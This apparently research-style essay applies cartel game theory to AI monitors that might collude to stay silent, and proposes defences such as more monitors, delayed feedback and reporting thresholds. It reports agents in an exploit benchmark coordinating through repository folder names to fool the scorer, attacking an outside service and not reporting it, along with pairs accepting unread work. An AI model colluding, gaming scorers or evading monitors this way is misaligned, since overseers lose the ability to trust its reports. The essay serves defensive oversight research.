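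But the agents don't need threats in this game. Suppose the partner's work is correct 90% of the time. Accepting it earns 9 points on average and rejecting it earns 1, whatever the partner decides. An agent interested only in points would accept even in the last episode, or with a partner it would never meet again. Since the agent has nothing to gain by defecting, neither its patience nor δ* matters. It could try to punish its partner by rejecting correct work, but that would leave each of them with 10 fewer points.

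Cahyono also tested whether agents in GPT-6-Luna pairs would lie or accept faulty work to help each other. In one test, an auditor asked each agent whether it had received its partner's complete log, and warned that a "no" would lose the partner 10 points. The colluding agents answered truthfully all 60 times. In another test, one agent admitted that its work might be wrong, reminded its partner that it had accepted the partner's last piece of work, and asked for the same in return. The partner accepted faulty work in only 2 of 27 cases.

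Colluding agents from all three models also resumed proper checking once they could send full logs, and then accepted deliberately faulty work in 2 of 135 cases. A cartel would have covered for its members by accepting such work, so these agents seem instead to have shared a view about what counted as enough evidence. They often kept this view when the reward stopped or when a new partner rejected everything they sent.

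"Collusion" therefore slightly overstates what most of the pairs did. Their verdicts were still misleading, because a principal would assume from an acceptance that somebody had read the log, and the pairs gained from giving them. But much of the blame lies with a rule that nobody could follow and a reward for ignoring it. It is unclear how often the same models would ignore a fault they had noticed, which is the case that matters most for monitors.

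### The message board

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated on a far larger scale. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but they all installed software through the same internal repository, where they could notice traces of one another's activity. Some tasks were impossible because the specified weakness gave no way to reach the flag.

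On July 8 an agent stuck on one of these tasks began asking for help through the names of folders it created in the repository. Within three hours 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. METR found that about 1,200 agents eventually used the board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They mostly wanted to know how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, AI readers classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help their peers or return a favour; an agent could have more than one motive. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

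Nobody had told the agents to organise, but they developed rules for working together. They assigned owners to shared files, asked others to hold off on risky actions, and gave one another vetoes. One agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher from a hacked system. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal before going ahead.

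Little of this looks like a bargain backed by threats. METR saw few explicit trades and did not notice agents free-riding on the work of others. The pressure it describes was mostly persuasion. Some agents even set up scripts to send the board information about the scorer after their own runs had ended. Self-interested players should stop cooperating at that point, because they can no longer be rewarded or punished.

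The agents still considered their own interests. Many of the volunteers believed their task was already lost. The agent that first suggested the scripts deleted its own shortly before finishing, after estimating that a riskier version had more than a 20% chance of spoiling its result.

No agent reported the misconduct to a human, which is the most troubling finding for AI oversight. METR searched all its transcripts and found at most six agents that had considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their task or saw no easy way to do it. Others posted their concerns on the message board. One used the board to call for urgent containment of a leaked private key, so its warning went to the agents involved in the misconduct rather than to anyone responsible for stopping it.

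Still, these agents were not monitors. OpenAI had not asked them to report on one another, and they could expect no bounty for it. They also had a common interest that colluding monitors may lack, because a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all, and the finder usually lost nothing by sharing it. The incident shows that agents can find each other and cooperate when their operator believes they are isolated. It is weak evidence about whether a monitor would stay silent if it had clear instructions to report, a person to report to and something to gain by reporting.

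### How much of this depends on punishment

Collusion needs a threat of punishment only if a participant could gain by defecting. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs could gain by undercutting each other, and they retaliated when the researchers forced a price cut, which makes them the clearest case of collusion backed by punishment. Sellers built on language models could also gain by undercutting. Their stated concerns about price wars and their response to the discount factor fit the theory, but neither shows that they would carry out a punishment, and *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* found no credible threats between its pretrained pricing policies. The pairs in Shi and colleagues' game had nothing to gain by defecting, and the agents on the message board usually had little. Those two cases are the most similar to AI oversight, and a shared habit and a common goal explain them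 better than threats do.

Which remedies a principal should try first depends on why the monitors stay quiet. Making monitors less able to punish one another helps only if they stay quiet for fear of punishment. If they share a low standard of evidence, rewarding correct reports or giving them a rule they can follow might help.

A principal could find out which problem it has by adapting the forced price cut. It would make one monitor report a fault that the others had passed, show them the report, and follow their verdicts over the next several rounds. If they began reporting everything and later drifted back to silence together, that would suggest punishment. If they carried on as before, habit would be the more likely explanation. If they started reporting and never stopped, they would have been staying silent only because no monitor had reported first.

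## The number of monitors

If monitors stay silent only because nobody has reported first, a larger group is more likely to contain one that will. Adding monitors also leaves each with a smaller share of any fixed gain from silence, and makes joint silence harder to establish. Which of these benefits a company gets depends on what the monitors gain from silence, whether they can talk to one another, and how many reports it takes to stop a batch of code.

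### Smaller shares

In the formula δ* = 1 − S/(nB), each extra monitor raises the critical discount factor by less than the one before. With S = B = 4, a third monitor raises it from 0.50 to 0.67, while a ninth raises it only from 0.875 to 0.89. By the same formula, the largest group that can stay silent has S / (B(1 − δ)) monitors. For monitors with a discount factor of 0.9, that is ten, so an eleventh would break up the arrangement. If the company doubled the bounty to 8, six monitors would be enough to break it up.

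The same arithmetic applies to a reviewed agent that tries to keep the monitors silent by giving them points. It has to give each monitor at least B(1 − δ) per round, which is 0.4 points when B = 4 and δ = 0.9. It would therefore have to give up at least 4 points per round with ten monitors and 8 with twenty.

None of this helps if each monitor's gain is the effort it saves by not writing a report. Call that saving s. It takes the place of S/n in the formula, which becomes

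δ* = 1 − s/B.

The threshold here does not depend on the number of monitors. With s = 1 and B = 4, it is 0.75 for two monitors and for two hundred. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) points to standard models of competing firms in which larger groups need less patience to collude. So before paying for more monitors, the company should work out what the present ones gain from silence, because adding monitors helps if they split a bonus, but a larger bounty would do more if they save effort.

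The number of monitors can still matter in the second case if monitors sometimes report when the arrangement requires silence. Suppose each does so in 2% of rounds, independently of the others, and one report ends the arrangement for good. Twelve monitors then all stay silent in a given round with probability 0.98¹², or about 0.78. This lowers a discount factor of 0.95 to an effective 0.745, just below the threshold of 0.75. But a more forgiving group could return to silence after a report, and monitors that are copies of one model may all report in the same rounds rather than independently.

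### Doubt about the others

The penalty for missing a fault that a colleague reports makes joint silence risky, and the risk grows with the number of monitors, even if each of them is fairly reliable. Martínez-Martínez and Normann work this out for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which any defection ends cooperation for good. If a player thinks each of the others will cooperate with probability p, all N − 1 of them will do so with probability p^(N−1). Count mutual cooperation as worth 1 point a round more than mutual defection, and suppose that defecting alone gains a player l points and cooperating alone loses it l points. Cooperating is then the better bet if

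p^(N−1) ≥ l(1 − δ)/δ.

With l = 1 and a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a player in a pair should cooperate if it thinks the other player has at least an 11% chance of cooperating. In a group of four, it needs to think each of the others has at least a 48% chance of cooperating, and in a group of nine, at least 76%. The critical discount factor is 0.5 in all three cases.

To test this, Martínez-Martínez and Normann had 142 people play in groups of two, three, four, six and nine, with payoffs chosen so that the critical discount factor did not depend on group size. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and saw how many of the others were cooperating but not which ones. Average cooperation fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more over the session, but larger groups did not, and in groups of four or more,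 everyone was hardly ever cooperating at the same time. The rarity of full cooperation matters more for monitors than the averages do, because collusion to stay silent fails if even one monitor reports.

In other sessions, where the players could also cooperate partially, cooperation fell sharply. This slightly favours asking monitors for a suspicion score instead of a yes-or-no flag, since a score allows a partial report.

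### Markets with people as sellers

Most experiments on group size put people in the role of competing firms, where a larger group both shrinks each firm's share and makes coordination harder. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reviews earlier experiments in which firms chose how much to produce, and reports new ones with two to five firms. Pairs colluded to some extent. Groups of three tended to produce the competitive quantity, and groups of four or five never colluded.

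Later work mostly supports this. In *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) combined a meta-analysis with two experiments of their own on 368 people. They found that tacit collusion falls from two firms to three and again from three to four, a second drop that earlier studies had been unable to confirm. More practice does not seem to help larger groups collude, since Oechssler, Roomets and Roth found that "four remain many" even after 1,200 periods. The effect of group size may be weaker among professionals. In *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Waichman and colleagues found more collusion in pairs than in groups of three, but the difference was not significant among managers.

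Group size affects collusion differently when the members can talk. In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012), groups of two to eight students sold an identical product to 300 simulated buyers who would pay up to 100. The cheapest seller got every sale. The groups first played 29 rounds without communicating, then 24 rounds with a minute of typed chat before each. The table also gives the critical discount factor, which is 1 − 1/n for a group of n.

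| Sellers | δ* | Average price without chat | Average price with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

After the twentieth round of each phase, the chance of another round was 5/6, or 0.83. If that chance is the discount factor, four sellers were patient enough to collude and eight were not. Yet four sellers barely colluded without chat, while eight sellers with chat held the price above half the maximum, slightly higher than pairs did without chat. The formula cannot explain this, because chat changes neither the payoffs nor δ*. Chat lets players agree on a plan and reassure one another, which removes much of the doubt that makes large groups fail to collude.

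*Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) reports a similar experiment in which firms chose quantities. It found no significant difference between groups of two, four and six firms once they could write to one another. But *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* reports that announcing intended prices, without conversation, helped only pairs of identical firms collude.

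These results may explain why actual cartels are not always small. Fonseca and Normann cite several studies of prosecuted cartels that found no simple relationship between collusion and the number of firms in an industry. Two firms may be able to get high prices without taking the risk of talking, so the cartels that authorities catch would come disproportionately from industries where firms had to talk.

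Using four or more monitors is a good defence against tacit collusion, but a poor one if the monitors can exchange messages. Blocking messages later may not be enough. Some of Fonseca and Normann's four-seller groups could chat only for the first half of the experiment. In the second half, their prices still averaged 67.0, compared with 6.0 for groups that had never talked.

### Markets with language models as sellers

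Keppo and colleagues repeated their pricing experiment with three, four and five copies of the same model, again with a stated discount factor of 0.95. They compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But the competitive price falls as sellers enter, so the table also gives the competitive price implied by their demand formula for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Competitive price for this many sellers | Above that price | Rounds until prices settled |
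|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% | Never, in 1,000 rounds |

Three sellers colluded more than two did. Their average price of $2.00 equals the monopoly price in a three-product version of this market. It is also a round number, which may have made it easier to agree on. The price dropped with four sellers and never settled with five, but even with five it stayed well above the competitive level in the adjusted comparison.

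Greater temptation to undercut does not explain the decline. Under the same demand formula, the critical discount factor for the monopoly price rises from about 0.39 with two sellers to about 0.62 with five, which is still far below 0.95. Five sellers could therefore have sustained the monopoly price, but they did not reach it. Their reasoning suggests the same doubt that seems to hold people back. Groups of three wrote about matching each other at $2.00, while groups of five wrote about tracking competitors to avoid "a race to the bottom". Part of the delay is an artefact, because prices counted as settled only once all the sellers had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds, which is harder with more sellers whatever their motives.

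The experiment covers one small model, and Keppo and colleagues tested a stronger one, GPT-5-mini, only in pairs. Those pairs raised prices by 57%, more than twice as much as pairs of the small model, so stronger models might also sustain collusion in larger groups. Going from two monitors to three has the least support from this evidence. A company relying only on the number of monitors to prevent collusion should probably use at least five.

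### Very large groups

Some very large groups do cooperate. In Quebec, a government-sanctioned cartel of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers accounts for over 90% of Canadian production. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, attribute the cartel's cooperation to close monitoring of each member's sales and to individual penalties ranging from fines to the loss of the farm.

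A player passes up a gain today only if taking it would change what the others see, and therefore how they behave later. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, turn this into a limit. Suppose payoffs in each round lie between 0 and 1, and one player's action changes the probability of anything the others might see by at most γ. Punishment can cost the player at most 1 in each later round, or δ/(1 − δ) in total. The expected cost of deviating is therefore at most

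γδ / (1 − δ),

and no equilibrium can make a player give up more than that in any round. If γ is small enough, the folk theorem's extra equilibria disappear and players do roughly what they would do in a single round. The full result uses a slightly broader condition called differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect individuals in databases.

Suppose 100 monitors learn only what share of them flagged a batch, and the company adds noise to that figure with a standard deviation of five percentage points. One report moves the share by one point, which makes γ about 0.08. With δ = 0.9, the fear of punishment could still outweigh a bounty worth 72% of the full range of payoffs. With 1,000 monitors, it could outweigh a bounty worth only about 7%. Few companies would put a thousand monitors on one batch, so with a realistic number of monitors the company would need to add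 much more noise.

The noise is also useless if the monitors can tell in some other way that somebody reported. If a single report holds up the batch, for example, they all lose the bonus and know why. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that one such yes-or-no signal can support cooperation in a group of any size, provided nobody ever acts by mistake. If players make mistakes, the signal becomes less useful as the group grows. Among 100 monitors that each report by accident 2% of the time, at least one of the other 99 will report in 86% of rounds, so a deliberate report usually makes no visible difference.

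Sugaya and Wolitzky generalise this with a measure from information theory. Channel capacity, C, is the most that the signal can be expected to reduce uncertainty about what all the players did. Their argument has three steps:

1. Because of the slips, a player's choice can affect the signal only as much as the signal carries information about that player.
2. If the slips are independent, the information about the separate players adds up to no more than C, so the signal carries at most C/N about the average player.
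3. In equilibrium, the amount that the average player could gain by deviating in a round is therefore at most k√(δC / ((1 − δ)N)), where k depends on the range of payoffs and how often players slip.

Cooperation is impossible when C/N is much smaller than 1 − δ. If the monitors learn only whether the batch merged, C stays fixed as their number grows, so the patience they need to cooperate, measured as 1/(1 − δ), must grow at least in proportion to that number. If they can see who reported, C grows with the number of monitors, and adding more no longer protects the company. Publishing each monitor's reports would therefore undo much of the benefit of having many monitors.

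The form of punishment matters too. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that collective punishment, such as all the monitors going back to honest reporting, cannot sustain cooperation in a large group with slips unless 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large in the number of players. Somebody in a large group slips so often that the group would have to either punish constantly or ignore most slips, and if it ignored most slips, one more would make little difference. A large group of colluding monitors would need some way to penalise individuals, as the syrup cartel does.

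These results describe how the requirements grow, but they don't give an exact limit for four or eight monitors. They also assume that slips are independent. If the slips are correlated across the whole group, as they might be among copies of one model, the bound no longer depends on the group's size.

### How many reports should count

So far, one report has been enough to stop a batch. This makes collusion hard, but it also means that a false alarm from any monitor stops a clean batch. Suppose nine monitors each flag 5% of clean batches and catch 80% of faults, roughly the performance of Hall and Thompson's best auditor on sandbagging, and that their errors are independent. Errors are rarely independent in practice, so the real benefit of nine monitors is smaller. The table compares three rules for stopping a batch, with S = B = 4 and the side gain going only to the monitors whose silence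 is needed.

| Reports needed to stop a batch | Monitors that must stay silent | δ* | Clean batches stopped | Faults missed by honest monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 9 | 0.89 | 37% | Almost none |
| 2 of 9 | 8 | 0.875 | 7% | Almost none |
| 5 of 9 (a majority) | 5 | 0.80 | Almost none | 2% |

Requiring reports from two of the nine monitors is a better compromise than requiring a majority. When the monitors are honest, a majority rule nearly eliminates false alarms and still catches 98% of faults. But five colluding monitors can outvote four honest ones, and a reviewed agent can choose the five that would accept the smallest bribes. Requiring two reports removes most of the false alarms, and colluders would still need eight of the nine monitors to prevent an alarm.

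Reviewers who see false alarms on more than a third of clean batches are likely to dismiss more of the correct flags too, which can give monitors another reason to stay silent.

The company can use different rules for stopping a batch and for investigating a report. It could require two reports to stop a batch but still check a random sample of lone reports and pay the bounty for the correct ones. If it checked a quarter of them, it would need a bounty of 16 to give monitors the same expected reward as a bounty of 4 with every report checked. A company that ignores lone reports cannot pay for them, so a monitor has no reason to report when the others stay silent.

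### Leaving it to the others

Adding monitors can also lead each one to do less. Sugaya and Wolitzky open by quoting David Hume, who thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not, because each "would lay the whole burden on others". Hume's reasoning implies that large cartels are hard to sustain, but it applies just as well to honest reporting, which each monitor may leave to the others.

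Suppose a monitor loses 1 point for the effort of reporting a fault, and every monitor loses 5 points if nobody reports it. Each does better if another monitor reports it. In the equilibrium where all monitors report with the same probability, each is indifferent between reporting and staying silent, so the chance that all the others stay silent must be one in five. The chance that nobody reports is then 4% with two monitors, 12% with four and 16% with eight. Adding monitors therefore makes an unreported fault more likely, even without collusion and however patient the monitors are.

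This happens because the monitors share the loss regardless of what each one did. The company can avoid it by judging each monitor on its own verdict, so that a monitor that passes a fault is penalized even if another monitor reports it. The company could also not tell monitors how many others are reading the batch, since a monitor that might be the only reader has less reason to leave the work to others.

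## What monitors observe of one another, and how often they interact

Colluding monitors can punish a report only if they find out about it. The calculations so far mostly assume that they find out at once and without error. In practice, the company controls much of what its monitors learn about one another, and when.

### Finding out who broke the silence

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) made the detection of cheating central to the economics of cartels. Any member that can break the agreement in secret gains by doing so, so the agreement lasts only if the others can enforce it, which mostly means detecting violations. A cartel that detects price cuts slowly, or misses many of them, has to keep its price close to the competitive level, where a cut brings little gain, or limit the agreement to customers it can check.

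Firms rarely see a secret discount directly. Stigler thought they mainly infer it from the extra business that the discounting firm wins. Monitors could similarly infer a report from a stalled batch, a missing bonus, or the absence of the faulty line in the next batch. The company therefore has to hide the consequences of a report for as long as it hides the report.

Small risks of discovery also add up. If a rival has a 1% chance of finding out about each discount, a firm that gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being discovered, and with 1,000 customers discovery is practically certain. A monitor that secretly reports many faults faces the same cumulative risk.

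The company itself can reveal to the other monitors that one of them has reported. Stigler noted that a buyer may reveal a secret discount to get other sellers to match it, but will learn not to if the seller then withdraws the offer. A company that forwards one monitor's report to the others for comment could then receive fewer reports.

### Delaying the news

Suppose the company hides each round's reports and points for k rounds and then reveals them in full. A monitor that starts reporting can collect the bounty in each of those k rounds before the others respond. Measured against honest reporting, this is worth

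B(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ),

while staying silent for good is still worth (S/n) / (1 − δ). Silence pays if S/n is at least B(1 − δᵏ), which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ 1 − S/(nB) = δ*.

With a delay, the monitors can sustain joint silence only if their discount factor raised to the power k reaches the old threshold. The table gives the shortest delay that breaks up joint silence, again with S = B = 4.

| Monitors | δ* | Delay needed if δ = 0.90 | If δ = 0.95 | If δ = 0.99 |
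|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 7 rounds | 14 rounds | 69 rounds |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3 rounds | 6 rounds | 29 rounds |
| 8 | 0.875 | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 14 rounds |

For four monitors with a discount factor of 0.95, delaying what they observe of one another by six rounds is enough to prevent sustained collusion. This is probably one of the least burdensome defences, since the company can still read each report and fix the fault immediately, as long as the monitors do not see the repaired code too soon. If the monitors are extremely patient, the delay must be very long.

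Leaks weaken it considerably. Suppose the company never reveals who reported, but the other monitors notice a lone report with probability q in each round. A monitor that keeps reporting until they notice can expect B / (1 − δ(1 − q)), and silence pays if

q ≥ (1 − δ)δ* / (δ(1 − δ*)).

With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, two monitors can sustain silence if they notice just over 5% of secret reports. Four monitors need to notice about 16%, and eight about 37%. Moderate secrecy therefore does little to stop two patient monitors from colluding, but it can stop a larger group.

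### Punishment when nobody has reported

Colluders who cannot see one another's conduct may still see something that depends on it. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how a cartel could use such a signal. Their firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which falls if somebody overproduces but also if demand happens to be weak. The cartel works as follows:

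1. The firms agree on a restricted output for each and on a trigger price.
2. As long as the market price stays above the trigger, they all keep to the restricted output.
3. If the price falls below the trigger, they all produce their competitive quantities for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price in the meantime.
4. They then go back to the restricted output.

A firm that produces a little more than its share earns more now but makes a price war slightly more likely. The agreement holds if, for every firm, the added risk of a price war offsets the extra earnings. No firm then cheats, but price wars still break out because demand is sometimes weak.

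When the price drops, each firm can work out that the others kept to the agreement and that weak demand caused the drop. The firms still go through with the price war, because if they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and every firm would do it. No threat is needed to keep firms in the price war, because competitive output is an equilibrium of a single round.

Green and Porter illustrate this with a trade association that publishes weekly prices. If the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week and each price war lasts ten weeks, the cartel has about one price war a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the cartel that ran American rail freight in the 1880s. In this model, recurring price wars help keep the cartel going, although observers had often taken them as evidence that a cartel was failing and that regulators need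 not step in.

Monitors could use a delayed batch in the same way. Suppose the company tells them only whether each batch merged, and other checks hold back a fraction a of all batches for unrelated reasons. The monitors stay silent until a batch fails to merge, report honestly for T rounds, and then fall silent again. The value of this arrangement to each monitor, over and above permanent honesty, is

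V = (1 − a)(S/n + δV) + aδᵀ⁺¹V.

A monitor that breaks the silence gets B + δᵀ⁺¹V, so the arrangement holds if V is at least that much. For four monitors with δ = 0.95, the shortest punishments that work are these:

| Batches held back for unrelated reasons | Rounds of honest reporting after each one | Share of all rounds with honest reporting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0% |
| 5% | 5 | 20% |
| 10% | 8 | 44% |
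| 15% | 22 | 77% |
| More than 16.7% | No length is enough | 100% |

Noise helps the company even when it does not end the collusion, because the monitors spend more of their time punishing one another, which they do by reporting honestly. If ordinary test failures already hold back some batches, the company gets this benefit without doing anything more, provided the monitors cannot tell those delays from delays caused by a report. Holding back clean batches on purpose would also work, but one batch in six is a lot to delay.

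If the monitors suddenly start reporting faults after a delayed batch, the principal should not assume that their collusion has ended, because under this model it may only be in its punishment phase.

Bernheim and Madsen (2014) point out in *Price Cutting and Business Stealing in Imperfect Cartels* that members of actual cartels sometimes cheat deliberately, and that the others often do not punish it even when they detect it. Standard models of repeated games, including Green and Porter's, do not explain either behavior.

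### When each monitor sees something different

In Green and Porter's model, all firms see the same price, so they start and end a price war together. Coordination is much harder if each player has a private signal. Suppose monitor A gets a hint that monitor B has reported a fault. A does not know whether monitor C got the same hint. If A starts reporting to punish B, C may conclude that A broke the agreement. And if A expects C to stay silent, A might do better to ignore the hint.

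*Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors* (Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2016) explains that finding equilibria in such games is extremely hard, since each player has to estimate what the others have seen and how they will respond. One solution is a strategy that makes this estimate unnecessary, which Ely and Välimäki found for the prisoner's dilemma. A player starts by cooperating. After a bad signal about its partner, it switches to defecting with a certain probability, and after a good signal it returns to cooperating with another. The two probabilities are chosen to make the partner earn the same by cooperating as by defecting, whatever the player has seen, so neither needs to guess the other's history.

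Iwasaki and colleagues give a condition under which this strategy is an equilibrium. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 point for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and −1 for cooperating alone. If signals are never wrong, the players need a discount factor of at least 0.50. If each signal is right 90% of the time, they need at least 0.625 and keep 87.5% of the gains from cooperation. At 80% accuracy, they need at least 0.83 and keep two thirds. At 75% or below, the condition fails for any discount factor below 1.

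Economists have also proved a general folk theorem for private signals, so private signals do not rule out collusion in theory. But Iwasaki and colleagues consider the theorem's strategies excessively complicated and note that they require almost complete patience. Language models also seem unlikely to arrive by themselves at a pair of finely tuned probabilities, especially since a player that is indifferent between cooperating and defecting has no positive reason to follow the strategy.

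Monitors can coordinate much more easily by talking. If they can tell one another what each has noticed, they can agree on whether somebody reported and when to start punishing. The company should therefore not rely on private signals to prevent collusion unless it also blocks messages between monitors.

### How often the monitors meet

If monitors see one another's reports exactly, meeting less often makes collusion harder. Suppose they discount the future because there is a 5% chance each day that the company will end the arrangement. With one batch a day, δ is 0.95. With one batch a week, it is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, which is too low for four monitors to stay silent but high enough for two. Weekly batches have the same effect on the threshold as daily batches with a delay of seven rounds. Spacing out the batches helps only if the monitors' patience depends on calendar time. If they expect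 to be replaced after a certain number of batches, it changes nothing.

When players observe one another imperfectly, more frequent interaction can make cooperation harder to sustain rather than easier. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter delay before players receive accumulated information. All three are equivalent when observation is perfect. When it is imperfect, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but the other two changes reduce the cooperation possible if the interest rate is already low.

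This is because a short period contains little evidence. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) gives the example of a dice game in which a player should lose about 15 of 50 rounds, but loses 20. A fair game would produce at least that many losses about one time in twelve, so the player has only some reason for suspicion. Losing at the same rate over a longer game is stronger evidence, since 40 losses in 100 rounds would happen by chance about one time in fifty, and 400 in 1,000 practically never. Players who decide after every few rounds whether to punish will therefore make many more mistakes than players who decide after a thousand.

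Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, found conditions under which price wars started by mistake use up the whole gain from collusion. Collusion is impossible when two firms can change their output very often and see a noisy price that depends only on their total output and moves without sudden jumps. This holds even if anyone could tell from the price whether the firms were colluding. Collusion works best when the firms have to keep their output fixed for some intermediate length of time. If they can change it too rarely, cheating is too profitable before anyone can respond, and if they can change it too often, they start too many price wars by mistake.

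Waiting for more evidence does not help the firms. Suppose they agree to review the price only after every two periods. A firm that sees a high price in the first period knows that a price war is unlikely, so it can overproduce in the second. If the price is low, each firm expects the other to cut back to help avoid a price war, so each has less reason to restrain itself in the first period. Forcing the firms to keep their output fixed for both periods would solve the problem, because they could not react to the first period's price.

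The makers of lysine, an amino acid, had a similar problem. They first tried to collude by watching a target price, but when the price fell they could not tell who was responsible, although one member, ADM, was overproducing. They then had their trade association collect each company's output every month, and required any company that sold more than its quota to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The monthly figures for each company gave them information in larger pieces, so they could see which member had cheated.

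For a company with AI monitors, delaying information therefore helps only if the information is exact and the monitors would eventually get it anyway. Collecting noisy statistics into a monthly summary could make collusion easier, especially if the summary lists each monitor separately. If the company has to release something, a vague total in small, frequent instalments is safer.

The effect of frequent decisions also depends on the kind of news players receive. In the model of Pearce and colleagues, players observe sudden events instead of a continuously changing price. If the events are good news, such as a sign that the partner has cooperated, frequent decisions make cooperation impossible, because a short period without good news is almost no evidence that the partner has defected. If the events are bad news, players can punish when one occurs, and some cooperation remains possible.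 A delayed batch is bad news to colluding monitors, so making decisions more frequent would not stop them from using it as a signal.

Sugaya and Wolitzky put patience and information into one inequality, which holds for any equilibrium:

gain from deviating ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs).

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of what the players might see. The variance matters because players who see only noisy signals have to rely on punishments that actually occur from time to time, and these make their payoffs vary. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example of a prisoner's dilemma, with δ = 0.9, the inequality implies that both players can cooperate in at most 79% of rounds if each signal is right 60% of the time. The limit falls to 48% if signals are right 55% of the time and to 13% at 52%. (These percentages give later rounds less weight,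 in line with δ.)

Shorter rounds do not necessarily make collusion easier. Halving the length of a round roughly halves both 1 − δ and the information the round contains, so the ratio between them in the inequality hardly changes. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore measure patience relative to the rate at which information arrives, not calendar time. The inequality also holds however the signals are distributed among the players, so a company that limits the total information available to its monitors does not need to know which of them has it.

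Experiments on people only weakly support the reversal. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2012), Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had 96 students play in pairs as firms that saw only a noisy price. Each student chose to produce three or four units and had to keep that choice for one, two or three periods, depending on the session. Given the payoffs, collusion could be an equilibrium only when choices lasted two periods.

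| Periods between decisions | Can collusion be an equilibrium? | Choices to restrict output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 24.7% |
| 2 | Yes | 25.4% |
| 3 | No | 20.5% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Learning had some effect, since collusion declined over the seven games in the sessions with one and three periods, though not in those with two. But the difference between one period and two was still not significant in the last two games. People seem to need time to learn that reacting quickly to noise hurts them, and it is not known whether language models would learn this. A company would therefore be unwise to speed up its reviews in the hope that its monitors will punish one another by mistake.

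### Known endings and high stakes

Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a known last round need not prevent collusion. Experiments suggest that the number of rounds before the end matters. Bigoni and colleagues describe a study by Friedman and Oprea in which pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for exactly 60 seconds and could see each other's choices. The median cooperation rate was up to 90% among players who could change their choice almost continuously, while those who could choose only once hardly cooperated.

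All the players in that study knew when the game would end. When players can react almost immediately, one that defects early gains very little before its partner responds, so players lose little by cooperating until near the end. Telling a group of monitors that they will work together for one day may therefore do nothing to prevent collusion if they exchange thousands of verdicts that day. Giving them one or two large batches to review together should work much better.

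A single round with unusually high stakes can also break the silence. Suppose one batch carries m times the usual bonus and bounty. A monitor that reports it gains m(B − S/n) immediately and gives up S/n in every later round, so it stays silent only if

m ≤ δ(S/n) / ((1 − δ)(B − S/n)).

With δ = 0.95 and S = B = 4, two monitors stay silent unless the stakes exceed 19 times the usual level. This threshold falls to 6.3 times for four monitors and 2.7 times for eight. If the company raises only the bounty, four monitors break their silence once it exceeds 20 points, five times the usual amount.

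Colluding monitors could adapt by letting one another report in such rounds and then going back to silence. Stigler expected something similar of cartels, whose members often keep to the agreed price for small buyers but secretly undercut it for large ones. The company would still learn about the faults with the highest stakes, though not the rest, so it makes sense to attach the largest bounties to the most dangerous kinds of fault.

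If the company announces the special batch in advance and the monitors expect it to end their arrangement for good, the batch acts as a known last round, and they could break their silence before it arrives. If they expect to resume their silence afterward, the announcement gives them time to plan for the batch.

### Patience in a model whose context ends

A firm's discount factor reflects interest rates and the chance that it will go out of business. It is less obvious what the number means for a language model. A model works within a context, the text it can take into account at one time, and once that context ends it keeps nothing unless someone or something carries information over to the next. (Notes and other forms of memory complicate this, and they matter most when the company rotates its monitors.)

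As in the experiments on people, δ is most naturally read as the probability of another round, here within the same context. If a monitor's context includes 20 batches on average and could end after any of them, δ is 0.95. With four batches on average, δ is 0.75, the threshold for four monitors, and with a fresh context for every batch, it is zero.

This reading assumes that a model cares only about what happens within its own context, which may not be true. The agents on the message board in July 2026, for example, set up scripts that would help others after their own runs had ended. A model might also treat later copies of itself as the same player, in which case ending its context would barely affect its patience.

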